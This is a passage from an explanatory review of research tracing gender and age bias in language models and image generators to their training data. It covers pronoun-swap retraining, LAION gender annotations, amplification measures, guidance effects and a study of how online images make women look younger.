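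Yahia and colleagues found a similar pattern in over 780 saved copies. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, stereotyping rose most steeply within the first 7% of pre-training, the long first pass over the data, and then levelled off. Preferences did not correlate with word counts at the start, when the weights were random, but did so consistently from step 2,000 onwards. Yahia and colleagues conjecture that a model picks up stereotypes through the same word patterns that teach it to write fluently. The timing fits this explanation but would also fit others, because models learn almost all the basics of language in the same period.

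Chance also affects the scores. Ten Pythia runs differed only in their random seed, which fixes the starting weights and other random choices in training, yet their overall scores on one stereotype test varied by about four percentage points. Scores for some narrower categories varied far more, so researchers who study a single model can mistake a chance result of training for an effect of the text.

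### Editing the text and retraining

Correlations don't show whether the word counts cause the bias. To find out, researchers have to change the text and hold everything else fixed. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) reran the last 7% of models' training with masculine pronouns in the text changed to feminine ones. For one model, they also reran the last 21%. The retrained models made fewer stereotyped choices on two tests and were only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. On one of the tests, which involves working out whom a pronoun refers to, the largest model went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite.

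This was a blunt intervention, because it put "she" next to plumbers and nurses alike. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a more targeted one in OLMo 2. Their test sentences included "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The model had to identify which person "she" referred to. The researchers selected sentences that the model got right with the stereotyped pronoun and wrong with the other. They found training documents that mentioned the same professions and changed stereotyped pronouns to "she" for mostly male jobs and "he" for mostly female ones. They then retrained the model over a short stretch of early training, 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger.

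Bias fell in both models and for both groups of jobs, more so in the smaller model. Because even exact repeats of the same training gave slightly different results, Nadkarni and colleagues ran each version three times and compared the edited runs with repeats on the original text. This is good evidence that pronouns near job titles help cause the bias, though they are not the only cause, since some bias remained. The swap covered only a short stretch of training, and the model kept what it had learned earlier. In a parallel experiment on facts, removing recent documents that mentioned both "Paris" and "France", for example, similarly made such facts harder to learn but didn't prevent the model from learning them.

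Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of text and found that leaving out Reddit moved gender scores closer to neutral on both tests. This fits Bender and colleagues' concern about Reddit's mostly male users. However, leaving out Reddit moved race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. The 25 models otherwise had broadly similar patterns of bias, which suggests that the stereotypes are spread across many kinds of writing.

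### What word counts don't explain

Output matches the training data less closely after post-training. Thaler and colleagues tested two post-trained versions of OLMo 7B and found that women's share of the output was higher than their share in Dolma, by an average of 11 points in one version and 27 in the other. The data for the first stage of post-training were 61% male, which is less skewed than Dolma and may explain some of the shift. The second stage used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both contained more male words than female ones, but the rejected answers were more skewed. This training pushes a model away from the rejected answers, so it could increase the number of women in the output.

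That can't be the whole explanation. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked four successive versions of OLMo 3 for stories about people in 15 occupations, without specifying gender. The first stage of post-training, which uses example answers, multiplied the odds of a female character by 2.31 compared with the base model. After the last stage, the odds were 3.14 times the base model's, enough to turn an even split into 76% women. Yet female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in the example answers, and most mentions of the chosen occupations there referred to men.

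The base model can't follow instructions, so it got a different prompt, which may explain part of the first jump. The estimates for the three later versions also overlap too much to show that every stage added women. But in a preliminary check, the base model already assumed more women than US labour statistics report for nearly all of the 84 occupations, whereas the first OLMo had assumed fewer women than its male-skewed data. Gadhia and colleagues did not trace the newer base model's surplus to its pre-training text, so its source remains unknown.

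The ranking of jobs was harder to change than the total. The odds that OLMo 3 would make a secretary female were about 8 times the odds for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were 0.006 times those for an artist. Yahia and colleagues found signs of the same persistence inside the networks. They scrambled the word for the person or group in a sentence, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype, then restored the network's original activity at one point and measured how much of the preference returned. In the post-trained version, activity copied from the pre-trained version worked about as well as the post-trained version's own activity. Post-training can therefore add many women to a model's stories while leaving the associations the model learned from the original text largely in place.

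## Tracing image generators back to captioned web pictures

An image generator learns from pictures and their captions, so tracing its gender associations means examining both. Few developers let outsiders see their training pictures, but early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION, a series of public collections of captioned web images. Researchers can therefore compare the pictures of engineers, nurses and sailors used to train these models with the ones the models generate.

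### Labelling 200 million people

LAION-400M pairs about 400 million images with their alt text, the short description that a web page stores with a picture. The pairs come from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. LAION used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image, to keep only the pairs that seemed to match. A later version, LAION-5B, has billions of pairs.

The collection came without gender labels. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, added them in three steps:

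1. Detection software drew a box around every person it found, about 277 million boxes in all. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because software and people no longer agreed reliably about gender in pictures that small. About 200 million boxes remained.
2. Three AI models labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers picked 100,000 of these, nearly all of them boxes on which the three models agreed.
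3. They trained a classifier on the 100,000 boxes and used it to label the rest.

The classifier matched 97.2% of the labels in a held-out part of the 100,000, but those labels also came from AI models. On two datasets that people had labelled, it was right 95% and 90% of the time. Two annotators then checked 648 images. They never labelled someone a man whom the classifier had labelled a woman, or the reverse. Their labels did differ from the classifier's for people who were mostly hidden, whom it sometimes labelled from their clothes alone. The detector was less reliable. In a check of 200 images, 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% had a person without a box.

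About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women, with the rest mixed or unclear, so men made up 55% of the people with a clear label. Girrbach and colleagues think this imbalance explains why CLIP models treat men as the default, though a 55 to 45 split seems a small difference to explain that. The captions also linked men with words such as "burglar" and "fraud" 57% more often than expected from their share of the pictures. Among non-neutral captions, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% of those for women.

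### Comparing the data with the models

Girrbach and colleagues then used the labels to test whether words associated with women in LAION are also associated with women in the models. They started with a published list of social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and kept the 2,261 that were in a standard dictionary database and occurred at least 100 times in the captions. For each category, they found the captions containing the word, kept the images that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women.

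They measured the same share in Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 using prompts such as "A picture of a sailor", generating pictures until they had 100 that each showed exactly one man or woman, or had made 500 attempts. CLIP doesn't generate pictures, so they tested it with a version of Caliskan and colleagues' association test that used pictures of women and men instead of names. CLIP is relevant because early versions of Stable Diffusion use its text encoder to process prompts.

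The data and the models correlated fairly well, at 0.80 for both versions of Stable Diffusion. For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, the correlation ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, depending on which pictures of women and men the researchers used in the test, and was highest with pictures from LAION itself. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. Correlations were lower on another list of words, which included more adjectives, probably because adjectives often describe things other than people.

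Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in the models. This is easy to misread as meaning that training data cause 60–70% of the bias. The figure is *R*², which measures how well a straight line predicts one set of numbers from another. Plot every category as a point, with its share of women in the data on one axis and its share in the output on the other, and draw the line that fits best. Then

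*R*² = 1 − (variation of the points around the line) / (total variation in the output)

An *R*² of 1 means that every point is on the line, and 0 means that the line is no better than guessing the average for every category. The values were 0.57 to 0.71 for CLIP, and 0.64 and 0.63 for the two versions of Stable Diffusion. *R*² is based on squared distances, which makes the fit seem closer than it is. With an *R*² of 0.64, points are typically still √0.36, or 60%, as far from the line as they are from the average.

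*R*² also doesn't depend on the line's position or steepness. The table shows three invented generators, all with an *R*² of exactly 1.

| Category | Women in training data | Output of a faithful model | Output of an amplifying model | Output of a model that drops women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Baker | 40% | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Florist | 60% | 60% | 65% | 45% |
| Nurse | 80% | 80% | 95% | 65% |

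The data predict the output perfectly in each case, but only the faithful model's output has the same proportions as its data. A good fit is therefore evidence that a model follows the ranking in its training data, but it does not show whether the model exaggerates.

The match between LAION and the output doesn't establish causation either. Stable Diffusion's text encoder was trained on pictures and captions that OpenAI never published, and these probably associate sailors with men too. If so, some of the match could come from the encoder's training data rather than from LAION. Girrbach and colleagues measured LAION-400M, while Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, which they expect to be similar.

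The remaining 30–40% of the variation may not come from the model itself. Labelling mistakes and curved relationships both lower the fit, although allowing for curves raised *R*² by only one to three percentage points. Indirect links could matter more. If "welder" often appears near "helmet", and "helmet" usually goes with men, a model could associate welders with men even if few captions mention a welder. Counting only the pictures captioned "welder" would miss this indirect link.

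### A formula for amplification

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured directly whether a generator exaggerates. They studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which are now several generations old, and 62 occupations. For each occupation they sampled 500 training images whose captions mentioned the job. They also generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". If *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training pictures, then

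amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

The formula shows how many percentage points further the output is from an even split than the data are. A negative result means the model reduced the skew.

Seshadri and colleagues illustrate the problem with engineers. Women are 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the output. Those shares are 25 and 40 points below an even split, so amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points. But the 25% is an average of two very different groups. Women are 40% of the engineers whose captions mention gender and only 10% of those whose captions don't. The prompt doesn't mention gender either, so Seshadri and colleagues argue that the second group is the proper comparison. Amplification is then 40 − 40 = 0.

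The figures in the paper's appendix are less neat. Women make up 20.6% of the engineers in the training images, and between 0% and 2.6% of those version 1.4 generates, depending on the prompt. If the 10% figure is right for captions that don't mention gender, about 9 points of amplification would remain. Version 1.5 comes close to the illustration with one prompt (10.6% women) but not with the other three.

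### Captions mention what is unexpected

The correction works because people mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. They write "male nurse", for example, but seldom "female nurse". Seshadri and colleagues found gender words, pronouns or gendered first names in 68% of the captions for female mechanics, but in only 30% of those for male mechanics. Across the 62 occupations, caption writers tended to mention that someone was a woman more often when the job's pictures showed fewer women (a correlation of −0.46).

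Out of every 1,000 mechanics in the training sample, 176 would be women, and about 56 of those women (32%) would have captions that don't mention gender. About 577 of the 824 men (70%) would also have such captions. Women would therefore be about 9% of the 633 mechanics whose captions don't mention gender. A model that learned these captions perfectly would draw about half as many women for "mechanic" as a count of all the pictures suggests.

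Captions differ from prompts in other ways. The presidents pictured in LAION include the heads of Planned Parenthood and a local business association, but Stable Diffusion generates heads of state, often American ones, for the prompt "president". To allow for this, Seshadri and colleagues used software that turns sentences into vectors to choose the 500 captions closest to each prompt. The chosen captions for "president" were mostly about world leaders. The table shows how average amplification in version 1.4 fell as the captions became more like the prompts.

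| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the job | 12.57 points |
| Captions without gender words or names | 8.66 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 points |

The last figure combines prompts with very different results. For "A photo of the face of", amplification fell from 10.24 points to 1.11, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. For "A portrait photo of", it fell from 17.57 to 8.72, so about half remained. Amplification also remained statistically significant for "A photo of … at work".

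The researchers then used the training captions themselves as prompts, and average amplification dropped to 0.68 points. The average is so low partly because some captions specify gender, such as "young female mechanic", and the model drew the stated gender 98% of the time. Captions that don't specify gender are a fairer test, and amplification for them was still small, at 2.05 points.

### Jobs that change sides

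The averages leave out occupations that are mostly one gender in the training data and mostly the other in the output, because the formula gives misleading results for them. For example, women are 30.2% of the surgeons in the training sample and 82.5% of those that version 1.4 drew for the face prompt. The formula would count that as 12.7 points of amplification, although the model reversed the skew.

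Such reversals are common. In the paper's appendix, the majority gender flips for 14 of the 62 occupations with the face prompt. Eight switch to mostly women, including athletes, bakers, researchers and writers, and six to mostly men, including dentists and psychologists. Some of these jobs were nearly balanced in the training data, so a modest shift was enough. But women are 65.2% of supervisors in the training pictures and at most 18.3% in the output, whichever prompt is used. Seshadri and colleagues say that more research is needed to explain this. It may be partly because captions use a word like "supervisor" differently from prompts. Still, the reversals are harder to reconcile with the mirror argument than amplification is, because an exaggerated stereotype leans in the same direction as the data.

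Small changes in a prompt's wording also affect the share of women in the images. Women were 9% of the attorneys generated from the prompt "A portrait photo of an attorney" and 65% of those from "A photo of an attorney at work". That gap is several times the average amplification, so no single percentage describes how often version 1.4 depicts attorneys as women.

### Whether the correction explains amplification away

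Training rewards a model for fitting its data, so Seshadri and colleagues asked why it would exaggerate the gender imbalance in that data. They concluded that it mostly doesn't. The model learns how often women appear with one kind of caption, and researchers had compared its output with captions of another kind. As an account of what happens inside the model, this is convincing for most of the gap between training data and output, because two quite different corrections both reduced the gap, and neither selects captions by the gender of the person pictured.

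But the correction doesn't change what users see. Someone who types an ordinary prompt like "a mechanic" gets a far smaller share of women than there is among the mechanics in the training pictures. The person who wrote the caption could see that the mechanic was a man and left out "male" because it seemed too obvious to mention. From such captions, the model learns that a mechanic without further description is a man, and it applies this to users who didn't mean to ask for one. The output therefore amplifies the skew in the training pictures as a whole, while roughly matching the skew among pictures whose captions omit gender.

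Seshadri and colleagues seem to accept much of this. They write that their methods don't close the gap between training data and how people use the models, and they suggest rewriting captions to resemble real prompts. They also mention earlier work by Friedrich and colleagues, who selected training pictures by how well the images, rather than their captions, matched the prompt, and found amplification. The two results are compatible if the extra skew comes largely from what captions leave out.

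Later papers cite the 2023 paper for different conclusions. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the claim that generated images are generally more skewed than the training data. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) cites it as showing that much of the apparent amplification comes from the mismatch between captions and prompts, though some remains. The first claim is based on the 12.57-point figure, and the second on the fall to 4.35.

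An image generator could mirror its training pictures or the habits of the people who captioned them. About 18% of the mechanics it drew would be women if it copied the pictures, and about 9% if it copied the captioners' habits, which express a belief about who a mechanic normally is. For three of the prompts, between 0% and 2% of the mechanics version 1.4 drew were women, which is below both figures but closer to the second. For "A photo of a mechanic at work", the share was 35%, which neither explanation predicts.

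### Models that take no prompt

One way to remove the problem of captions is to train a model without them. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* does this with CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 labelled traits, and with a collection of fashion pictures. Its models take no prompt and produce more pictures like the ones they learned from. The study uses the same classifier on real and generated pictures to keep labelling errors from affecting the comparison.

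The proportions barely changed between the data and the output. For traits that are usually clear-cut, such as "male", "eyeglasses" and "bald", the share differed by an average of 0.71 percentage points. For traits that are a matter of degree, such as "young", "attractive" and "heavy makeup", the average was 3.25 points. The researchers attribute the larger difference to the classifier's cut-off. Few faces are close to the line for "male", but many are close to the line between "young" and "not young", so a slight overall change in the pictures pushes a lot of them across it.

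This result supports the view that a diffusion model can reproduce the gender balance of its data. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) found that deeper models exaggerated the imbalance. They trained models of increasing depth on CelebA, again without prompts. Women are 58.3% of the faces in CelebA, but they were 59.7% of the output from a model with two encoding blocks (the stages that compress a picture into a more abstract form), 62.8% with four blocks and 71.2% with six. A two-block model with about as many weights as the six-block one produced 59.2%, so depth seems to matter rather than size.

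Hakemi and colleagues explain this by comparing a generator to someone who draws a face by remembering similar faces. A shallow model uses a few close matches, while a deeper one blends many, and in a large blend the majority usually dominates. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, the narrower models changed the proportions more, but this doesn't contradict the explanation because those models differed in width rather than depth.

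Most faces in CelebA are female, so the deeper models generated a larger share of women. This kind of amplification favours whichever group is already more common, and it can happen without any stereotype. Two models trained on the same faces could produce 60% and 71% women because their designers chose different numbers of blocks. However, CelebA is a small and unusual collection, and neither study shows how much depth matters in a commercial generator.

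### Turning up the prompt

Most image generators that do take prompts use a technique called guidance, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty one. The software then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = empty + *w* × (prompted − empty)

The number *w* is the guidance scale. At *w* = 1, the result is just the prediction with the prompt. Higher values strengthen the prompt's effect on the picture. If "engineer" makes a picture more likely to contain a helmet and a man, a higher scale makes both even more likely.

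An idealised calculation shows how this affects gender. Suppose that gender is the only thing that differs between pictures. The guided share of each gender is then proportional to

(share with the prompt)^*w* / (share with the empty prompt)^(*w* − 1)

If the empty prompt gives equal numbers of men and women and "engineer" gives 60% men, a guidance scale of 2 yields 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 69% men, the same exaggeration that a temperature of 0.5 produces in a language model. If the empty prompt gives 60% women and the job prompt gives half men and half women, a scale of 2 yields 60% men. Guidance creates a male majority that was in neither set of pictures because it exaggerates the difference between the job and the default, and the job is less female than the default.

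Newer generators show a similar pattern. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) divide a generator's bias into the part already present at a reference guidance scale and the part that guidance adds. They tested Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 on 25 occupations, with four wordings each, at low and high guidance. In FLUX.2, high guidance increased the majority gender's share in 96% of the cases where most US workers are men, but in only 40% of those where most are women. Where the share rose, the average increase was 18 points for men and 13 for women. Stable Diffusion 3 showed a weaker form of the same asymmetry.

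Kim and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the empty prompt, which leans female in both models. Job prompts that gave less than about 61–63% women at low guidance tended to become more male at high guidance. To test this explanation, they shifted the empty prompt towards "male". That threshold fell to 52% in Stable Diffusion 3 and 50% in FLUX.2, and the gap between male and female amplification narrowed. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed one component of a finished model and saw the predicted change. It doesn't show that the output is more skewed than the training data, since they didn't measure the data.

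Roos and colleagues compared the output of small models with their training data, which had a known skew. In one dataset of faces, nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. A model's output was less skewed than its training data with low guidance and few steps, but more skewed with high guidance. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, changing the number of steps alone moved the share of men among lawyers between 94.9% and 98.7%.

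Roos and colleagues ask which of these outputs represents what the model has learned. They suggest the one generated with a very large number of steps, which comes closest to solving the model's equations exactly. That convention is reasonable, but people don't use generators that way. It is hard to read a culture from generated pictures because the same weights can make the culture look more or less stereotyped than its own photographs do.

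### What only retraining could settle

None of these studies changed a text-to-image generator's training data and retrained it, as Nadkarni and colleagues did with pronouns in a language model. The closest evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, which has the same training objective but was trained on LAION. According to *Data Matters Most* (2025), making the network larger reduced gender skew in CLIP and increased it in OpenCLIP, so the effect of size seems to depend on the data. But the two datasets differ in many ways besides how they show women and men, and both models match pictures to text rather than generate pictures.

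Researchers could use Girrbach and colleagues' labels to run a proper experiment. They could retrain a model with one change at a time, either balancing the number of women and men pictured in each job, rewriting the captions to mention gender equally often for both, or replacing the text encoder. Comparing the retrained models would show how much the pictures, captions and encoder each contribute to gender bias. The experiment would be expensive because training at this scale takes a great deal of computing.

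Balancing the pictures of mechanics might not balance a generator's output. Suppose the training set showed 500 women and 500 men, and captions still mentioned gender for 68% of the women and 30% of the men. The captions that didn't mention it would describe 160 women and 350 men. A model that reproduced those proportions would generate women 31% of the time when prompted with "a mechanic".

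## Youth and beauty: online media compared with real populations

A model that copied its training data perfectly would still misrepresent women and men if the web already did. Tracing the model back to those data can't show whether they are accurate, so researchers need a trait that they can measure both online and in official records. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) chose age in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, the *Nature* study of stereotypes about older women that Stanford University described.

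### The dispute over whether stereotypes are accurate

Psychologists disagree about how often common stereotypes are true. Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein (2015), in *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals*, rank stereotype accuracy among the best-replicated findings in social psychology. In SPSP's *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, Jussim accuses other psychologists of showing that a habit of thought could exaggerate differences between groups, then assuming that the resulting stereotypes are wrong without comparing them with the groups themselves.

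The comparisons for gender partly support Jussim. Eagly and Hall pooled studies of what people believe about differences between women and men. In 85% of 673 estimates, people knew which gender scored higher, according to Aporia's *Round-up* (2025). PsyPost's *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* adds that people were worse at judging the size of a difference, which they sometimes exaggerated and sometimes understated. Even Naomi Ellemers, a critic of stereotypes, grants that they capture some real differences, in a review that Jussim criticizes in Nautilus' *Why did a major paper ignore evidence about gender stereotypes?*

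A match between belief and fact is hard to interpret, though, because beliefs can help create the facts. Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026) describes a cross-national study in which the belief that women are the more caring gender was strongest in countries where women were most concentrated in jobs such as teaching. Eagly, a co-author, concludes that gender stereotypes "are not fiction". But according to the University of Bern's *Gender stereotypes reflect what women and men do in their society*, people may also disapprove of those who break the pattern, such as a man who is exceptionally good with young children. Such disapproval could keep men out of teaching and so keep the stereotype accurate.

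Researchers argue about how to measure kindness or intelligence, but age is easier to study because stereotypes can't change a person's birth date. Guilbeault and colleagues found no clear difference between the ages of working women and men in US records since 2009. Jobs with more women didn't have younger workers either. In 2023, the correlation between women's share of an occupation and its median age was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. So if online media make women look younger than men at work, they aren't exaggerating a real difference in the workforce as a whole.

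An error about age wouldn't show that stereotypes about kindness are wrong too. Jussim's claim is also about what people believe, and a search engine could return misleading pictures even if people's beliefs were accurate.

### How old women and men look online

Guilbeault and colleagues took 3,495 names for kinds of people, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", from WordNet, a database of English words. In August 2020 they searched Google Images for each name and collected the top 100 results, then repeated the searches with "female" and "male" added. Software cropped the faces, and 6,392 people labelled them by gender and by one of seven age bands, with three people labelling each face. The researchers did the same with pictures from Wikipedia and added existing collections from sites such as IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, for a total of nearly 1.4 million images and videos.

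Women were younger than men in every collection. The table gives some of the gaps.

| Pictures | How the researchers knew the age | Women younger by |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities on IMDb | Birth date and date of photograph | 6.5 years |
| Celebrities in Google Images | Birth date and date of photograph | 5.35 years |
| Celebrities on Wikipedia | Birth date and date of photograph | 3.27 years |
| Faces from across the web (UTK) | Software estimate | 5.12 years |
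| Google Images, searches without gender | Human coders | 0.37 of an age band |
| Wikipedia, kinds of people | Human coders | 0.71 of an age band |

The age bands are between 6 and 20 years wide, so the last two figures don't convert neatly into years.

Estimates of age from faces can be wrong because make-up and photo editing can hide a person's age. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025), a set of expert reactions to the study, Nuria Oliver notes that beauty filters make people look almost six years younger on average. This problem does not affect the celebrity figures, which are based on birth dates.

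But the celebrity figures support a narrower conclusion than the others. If a photograph on IMDb shows an actress aged 26, she really was 26. The collection is a fairly accurate record of an industry that promotes younger women. Guilbeault and colleagues acknowledge this, pointing to hiring bias and objectification in entertainment. A model trained on these pictures would learn who gets cast and photographed, and this could happen even if nobody held a false belief about women's ages.

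The collections are also old. The news photographs date from 2008, the Flickr set from 2014 and the IMDb set from 2018. Several were built to train face-recognition software, and the study doesn't establish whether any were used to train an image generator.

### Comparing the pictures with the workforce

Guilbeault and colleagues matched 867 of their categories to occupations so they could compare the pictures directly with official figures. They could get the ages of women and men only for five broad industries, not for each occupation, so they averaged the Google pictures by industry. In sales, service and production, working women were older than working men in every year from 2019 to 2023, but in Google Images the men were older in all five industries.

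The age gaps in online pictures correlated only weakly with those in the official figures, at 0.13. The real gaps therefore account for less than 2% of the variation in the online gaps, which counts against the idea that online pictures simply record the workforce.

In the pictures, the tendency for men to look older than women was slightly stronger for high-status jobs. This tendency had a correlation of 0.08 with occupational status, as rated by a sample of 1,002 Americans, 0.11 with median earnings, and 0.04 with the pay gap between men and women in the same occupation. With hundreds of occupations, these correlations are statistically significant, but they are tiny. Status explains well under 1% of the variation in the age gap, although the paper's abstract could give the impression that it explains much of it by calling the gap "starkest" for high-status, well-paid work.

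There is also an innocent explanation that the industry figures can't rule out. Women entered some prestigious professions, such as medicine and law, in large numbers only in recent decades, so the women in those professions may really be younger than the men on average, even though the whole workforce shows no age gap. Settling this would require the ages of women and men in each occupation, which Guilbeault and colleagues couldn't get.

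### The same link in text

Delecourt told Dylan Walsh of UC Berkeley that the researchers also looked at text partly because make-up can't affect it. They used GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019, to place each of the 3,495 categories on two scales. One ran from female to male, based on 50 pairs of sentences such as "she is a girl" and "he is a boy". The other ran from young to old, based on similar pairs that differed in an age word. Categories closer to the male end also tended to be closer to the old end, with a correlation of 0.87. "Intern" and "secretary" scored as young and female, while "chairman of the board" scored as old and male. Eight other models gave similar results.

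This correlation is so much larger than those for pictures partly because it measures something different. The picture study tests whether women look younger than men in the same role. The text study tests whether roles linked with women are also linked with youth, without using any woman's age. The closest official figure is the correlation of −0.05 between an occupation's share of women and its median age. The text still looks badly distorted against that figure, but the comparison is inexact because official statistics have no separate row for interns and many of the 3,495 categories aren't jobs.

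Some of the 0.87 may come from ambiguous words. The researchers' "old" words for the older kind of word vectors included "senior", which is also a rank, so a model could link chairmen with "senior" without linking them to old age. People also call grown women "girls" at work more often than they call men "boys", which would tie female words to youth in any text that records ordinary speech. The results held when the researchers changed the words and sentences, so neither problem is likely to explain the whole figure. Guilbeault told Stanford University that the pattern in text suggests the link is "woven into the fabric of how we categorize and interpret people".

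### What googling a job did to people's estimates

The researchers then tested whether pictures like these affect beliefs. In November 2023 they recruited 500 Americans, of whom 459 finished. One randomly chosen group googled pictures of occupations, uploaded one for each, said whether it showed a man or a woman, and estimated the average age of people in the job. The control group googled unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. They estimated the average ages without seeing pictures of workers, and also said which gender they associated with each job. Each participant was given 22 of 54 occupations.

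People who uploaded a picture of a woman guessed a lower age for workers in the job, by 5.46 years, than people who uploaded a picture of a man. People chose their own pictures from the search results, so someone who already imagined dancers as young women might have picked a young woman. Oliver cites the difference as the amount by which Google searches amplify the age gap, but it may partly reflect what people already believed.

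Comparing the two groups gives a smaller effect. Control participants who thought of a job as mostly female guessed 2.15 years younger than those who thought of it as mostly male. Among people who had searched for pictures, the equivalent gap was 0.84 years wider. So the search added less than a year to a gap that people had brought with them. (Other experiments on viewers, including experiments with generated pictures, belong to a later stage of the argument.)

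The 2.15-year difference matters for the dispute about accuracy because this analysis compares people judging the same occupation. An occupation has only one average age, whichever gender a person associates with it, so real differences between jobs can't explain why the guesses differed. The participants' estimates also rose and fell with the official median ages. People knew roughly which jobs have older workers, as Jussim might expect, but an assumption about women still lowered their guesses.

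Control participants also preferred younger recruits for jobs they associated with women, with a correlation of 0.58 across the 54 occupations. This is weaker evidence of prejudice than it seems, because the occupations include fashion models, professional dancers and art students as well as chief executives. People may want a young fashion model for reasons unrelated to whether most models are women.

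### The résumés that ChatGPT wrote

In June 2024 Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small model then used in ChatGPT, write nearly 40,000 résumés for the same 54 occupations. They asked it to include a date of birth, a graduation date and years of relevant experience. Most prompts gave one of 32 names, half of them female, which the researchers had matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest.

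When the prompt gave a woman's name, the model wrote résumés for people who were on average 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience than when it gave a man's name. When the prompt gave no name and the model chose the gender, the men were 1.3 years older than the women. The prompts did not mention age, so the age gap must have come from the model.

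The researchers then had the model score each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, but each extra year of age added about 0.04 points more to a man's score than to a woman's, or about 1.2 points over 30 years. The difference is small, but it could matter to an employer who reads only the ten highest-scoring applications.

The bot scored older men highest, followed by older women, young women and young men. Because young women scored higher than young men, the bot was not simply marking women down. Reports often leave out the ranking below older men. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* says in its opening paragraph that the bot ranked female applicants as less qualified, and mentions young men only near the end.

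The scores are harder to interpret than the ages because the model was scoring résumés it had written itself. It may have given the older men longer careers or more impressive skills, and then scored them higher for that reason. The statistical analysis controlled for occupation and name but not for the rest of the résumé, so it doesn't show that the model would score two identical résumés differently. Real applicants also supply their own birth dates and jobs, so a recruiter who used such a model only for scoring would avoid the 1.6-year age gap in the generated résumés.

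Guilbeault and colleagues describe ChatGPT as amplifying the bias. Its output is more skewed than the workforce, but they didn't measure an age gap in its training text, so it is unknown whether the model widened or narrowed that gap. Ana Macanovic, a sociologist quoted by Nature Asia, uses safer wording, writing that the models "actively reproduced" the bias. Guilbeault told Stanford University that the source is probably human writing, but that companies' secrecy about training makes it nearly impossible to identify precisely.

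### Newer and independent evidence

GPT-4o mini is now several generations old. A later paper, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), reports that language models commonly score women higher than men, though the direction of the bias may depend on how researchers frame the task and word the job advertisement. Older women could still be at a disadvantage even if women score higher overall, since the direction depended on age in the 2024 experiment.

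*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found a similar pattern among real applicants. The gender gap was widest among people aged 46 to 55, of whom the agency shortlisted 13.3% of the men and 10.4% of the women. As with ChatGPT's scores, the age group with the widest gap also did best overall. Unlike ChatGPT, the agency shortlisted slightly fewer women than men even among the youngest applicants.

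For image generators, the closest study to a replication is small. Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025), in *The Digital Mirror*, made 602 usable pictures of workers with DALL·E 3 and Ideogram in spring 2024 and found wrinkles or grey hair in 29.8% of the men and 15.6% of the women. The gap appeared in both generators, but DALL·E 3 drew only 39 women, and just one of them showed any sign of age. Only four of all 192 women had grey hair. Women dye their hair more often than men, so counting grey hair exaggerates the difference in age, but wrinkles were also much more common on men.

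The experts whom Science Media Centre Spain consulted mostly praised the *Nature* study's scale and its use of official records. They also noted that the workforce figures and the human participants all came from the United States. Google's results looked similar when searches were run from six cities around the world, but the researchers had no workforce data from other countries to compare them with. One of the experts, Marian Blanco Ruiz, wanted closer qualitative work on how gender and age combine with race and class.

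### What generators do with beauty

Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, looked at beauty more broadly than youth alone. They wrote 1,496 prompts by combining "man", "woman" or "non-binary person" with features such as skin, eyes, nose and build. GPT-4 supplied adjectives for the features, such as "luminous" or "bloodshot" for eyes, and sorted them into positive, negative and neutral. Two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, each made one picture from every prompt and another from a longer description that a language model wrote from it, for a total of 5,984 pictures.

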